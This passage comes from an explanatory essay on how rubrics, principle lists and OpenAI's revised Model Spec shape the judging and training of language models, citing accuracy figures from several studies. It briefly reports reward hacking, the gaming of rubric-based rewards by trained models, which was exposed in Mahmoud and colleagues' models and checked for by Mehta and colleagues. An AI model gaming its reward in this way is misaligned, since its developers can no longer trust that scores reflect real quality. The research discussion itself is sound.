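They also argue that a list of criteria isn't expressive enough. Judges usually apply each criterion separately and unconditionally, so it is hard for a list to express a condition, a different procedure for each type of question, or a direct comparison between two answers. They propose replacing the list with a "skill", a page of instructions that sets out a procedure as well as principles. With a skill, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose to 70.5%.

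A skill is also written in English, so this result counts against the list format, not against natural language. Some of the 20-point difference between the skill and the rubrics probably comes from information rather than format, because the system that wrote the skill learned from 100 cases with known answers, while the system that wrote the rubrics saw only the question.

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, show how much depends on the particular rubric. They had two models write several rubrics for each question, had GPT-5 rate the rubrics, and picked 300 questions for which a model had written at least one good rubric and one bad one. The table gives the judges' accuracy:

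| Rubric | Judge based on Qwen3-8B | Judge based on Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Chosen at random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Low-rated | 49.3% | 39.6% |
| High-rated | 74.7% | 58.5% |

GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well a rubric separated the preferred answer from the other one. A high-rated rubric was therefore likely to favor the right answer, and a developer who doesn't yet know the right answer can't select rubrics this way. Still, the results show that judges follow rubrics, including bad ones.

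Mehta and colleagues defend rubrics written by experts. They work at Surge AI, which sells such work, so they have an interest in the result. Their experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 tasks, such as drafting business documents and making schedules. After training on about 900 of the tasks, a small model met 73.4% of the criteria on the remaining tasks, up from 57.9%. It also improved on two tests by other organisations, from 28.2% to 36.6% and from 41.1% to 51.2%.

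Their method addresses several of the failures above. Before writing any criteria, an expert reads several answers and restates what the user wants. For example, if someone asks for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish, a criterion that rewards lists of beginner's vocabulary would fit the wording of the request but not what the user needs. The expert then has a judge apply each criterion to an answer, edits the answer so that the verdict should change, and checks that it does. One judge decided that a poem broke the rule "avoid alliteration" because it contained "his heart", so the expert rewrote the rule to define poetic alliteration.

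This is good evidence that careful rubrics can teach skills that carry over to new tests. It is weaker evidence about missing criteria, because users had already stated many of the requirements in these tasks. Mehta and colleagues looked for reward hacking by reading a sample of answers and found no systematic decline, but they didn't run the rubric-free comparison that exposed the problem in Mahmoud and colleagues' models. They also trained each model only once.

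Both human and model writers apparently produce better rubrics when they can see actual answers, and this may matter more than whether the writer is an expert. Mehta and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, RubricBench, that found a gap of about 27 points in accuracy between human and model-written rubrics. But in a test by Gunjal and colleagues, a model trained on doctors' rubrics scored 34.8% on HealthBench, while one trained on rubrics from a model that had seen a reference answer scored 35.9%. When the rubric-writing model hadn't seen the reference answer, the score was only 32.0%. Yue and colleagues' rubric writer hadn't seen an answer either.

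### Rebuilding people's choices from principles

Researchers can also start with choices people have already made and measure how many a short list of principles reproduces. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for this. A language model proposes principles that would explain a sample of choices. The method groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, tests how well each helps a model reproduce the choices, and discards the weakest.

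Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, applied this to three collections of choices between chatbot answers, using six language models and lists of 30 principles. They also tried an improved version that rewrites weak principles after seeing where they fail. The table gives the share of new choices that each method reproduced, where tossing a coin would get 50%:

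| How the principles combine | Original principles | Improved principles |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the list and decides | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Each principle votes and the majority wins | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| The most accurate principle that applies decides | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| A decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The written principles fail to match about a third of the choices. Too few examples can explain only a small part of this, because majority voting reached just 70.2% even on the choices used to select the improved principles. But the mismatches don't all show a limit of English, because the collections pool choices from many people, and no single list can match two people who want opposite things from the same pair of answers. People also contradict themselves, as the kidney studies found.

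Part of the problem is that a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. With the original principles, a language model and a majority vote agreed on only 73% of choices. The principles are also ambiguous. When two different models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed about 73% of the time on which answer it favoured, compared with 81% for the same model asked twice.

Some ways of combining principles also take much longer to write out than others. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least 2^((*d*−1)/2) leaves, or end points, to reproduce a majority vote among an odd number *d* of principles. For 31 principles that is 32,768 leaves, while a strict order of priority needs only 63. A designer who keeps the tree small enough to read therefore biases it towards a priority order, whether or not people make choices that way.

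A wrong verdict can have several causes, and each calls for a different test:

| Cause | In the parent's case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misread a criterion | The rubric says "both or neither", and the judge passes a plan for Ana alone | Give the same plan and criterion to a better judge or a person |
| Nobody stated the criterion | The rubric covers cost and safety but not equal treatment | Add the sentence and see whether the verdict changes |
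| The scoring format can't use the criterion | The judge sees Ben's party but not Ana's | Add the sentence, then also show both plans; only the second step helps |
| English can't state the criterion | The parent recognises fair plans, but no description lets anyone else do so | Keep rewording it with a careful judge who sees everything relevant |

These causes can overlap. The judge who objected to "his heart" misread the rule, but the expert fixed the problem by saying more. It would be hard to find evidence for the last cause, that English can't state the preference, because a failed description might just be a poor one. Clifford and colleagues roughly tested this by rewriting principles, which recovered only one percentage point when a language model made the decision. But their data can't separate the remaining causes, and none of these studies has found a preference that English clearly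 can't state.

### Five values instead of detailed rules

Developers also have to decide how specific their written guidance should be. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version, introduced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had a separate section of default guidance on formatting and delivery. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The company's reason, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

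The main gain is that a model can handle cases nobody foresaw. Suppose a rule says to present every plan as bullet points, but the parent wants a plan to read aloud to the children at bedtime. Following the rule would be a mistake, and a model that considers what the plan is for can write it as a story instead. The new Spec also explains how a model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand what people want. This could help with the birthday parties, because a model that remembers Ana's party has the information that a judge of Ben's plan lacks.

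Compliance with a value such as care is harder to check than compliance with a specific rule. Two people will nearly always agree on whether an answer uses bullet points, but whether it shows care is a matter of judgment. If the model plans a big party for Ana and a small one for Ben, the parent can't point to a sentence that the model violated. One reviewer might say that the model faithfully did what the parent asked each time, and another that it ignored the context. Clifford and colleagues' results suggest that different models would also interpret the five values differently, although the Spec explains its values at length and the principles in their study were short and machine-written.

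Worked examples could rule out some readings of a principle, but only if the examples are hard enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't show what the Spec requires in difficult cases. An example rules out a reading only if that reading gives the wrong answer. If there are plenty of zoo tickets, both children go under every sensible reading of "care". If only one ticket is left, the answer depends on whether "care" means maximising outings or treating the children alike.

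The Spec keeps firm safety boundaries, and Mowshowitz finds the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice, so the change is smaller than "a move from rules to values" might suggest. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), OpenAI says that today's models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec, so their behaviour can't settle whether the new approach works. The company could make the values easier to check by writing a set of hard cases, withholding its preferred answers, and measuring how often independent readers reach those answers from the Spec alone.
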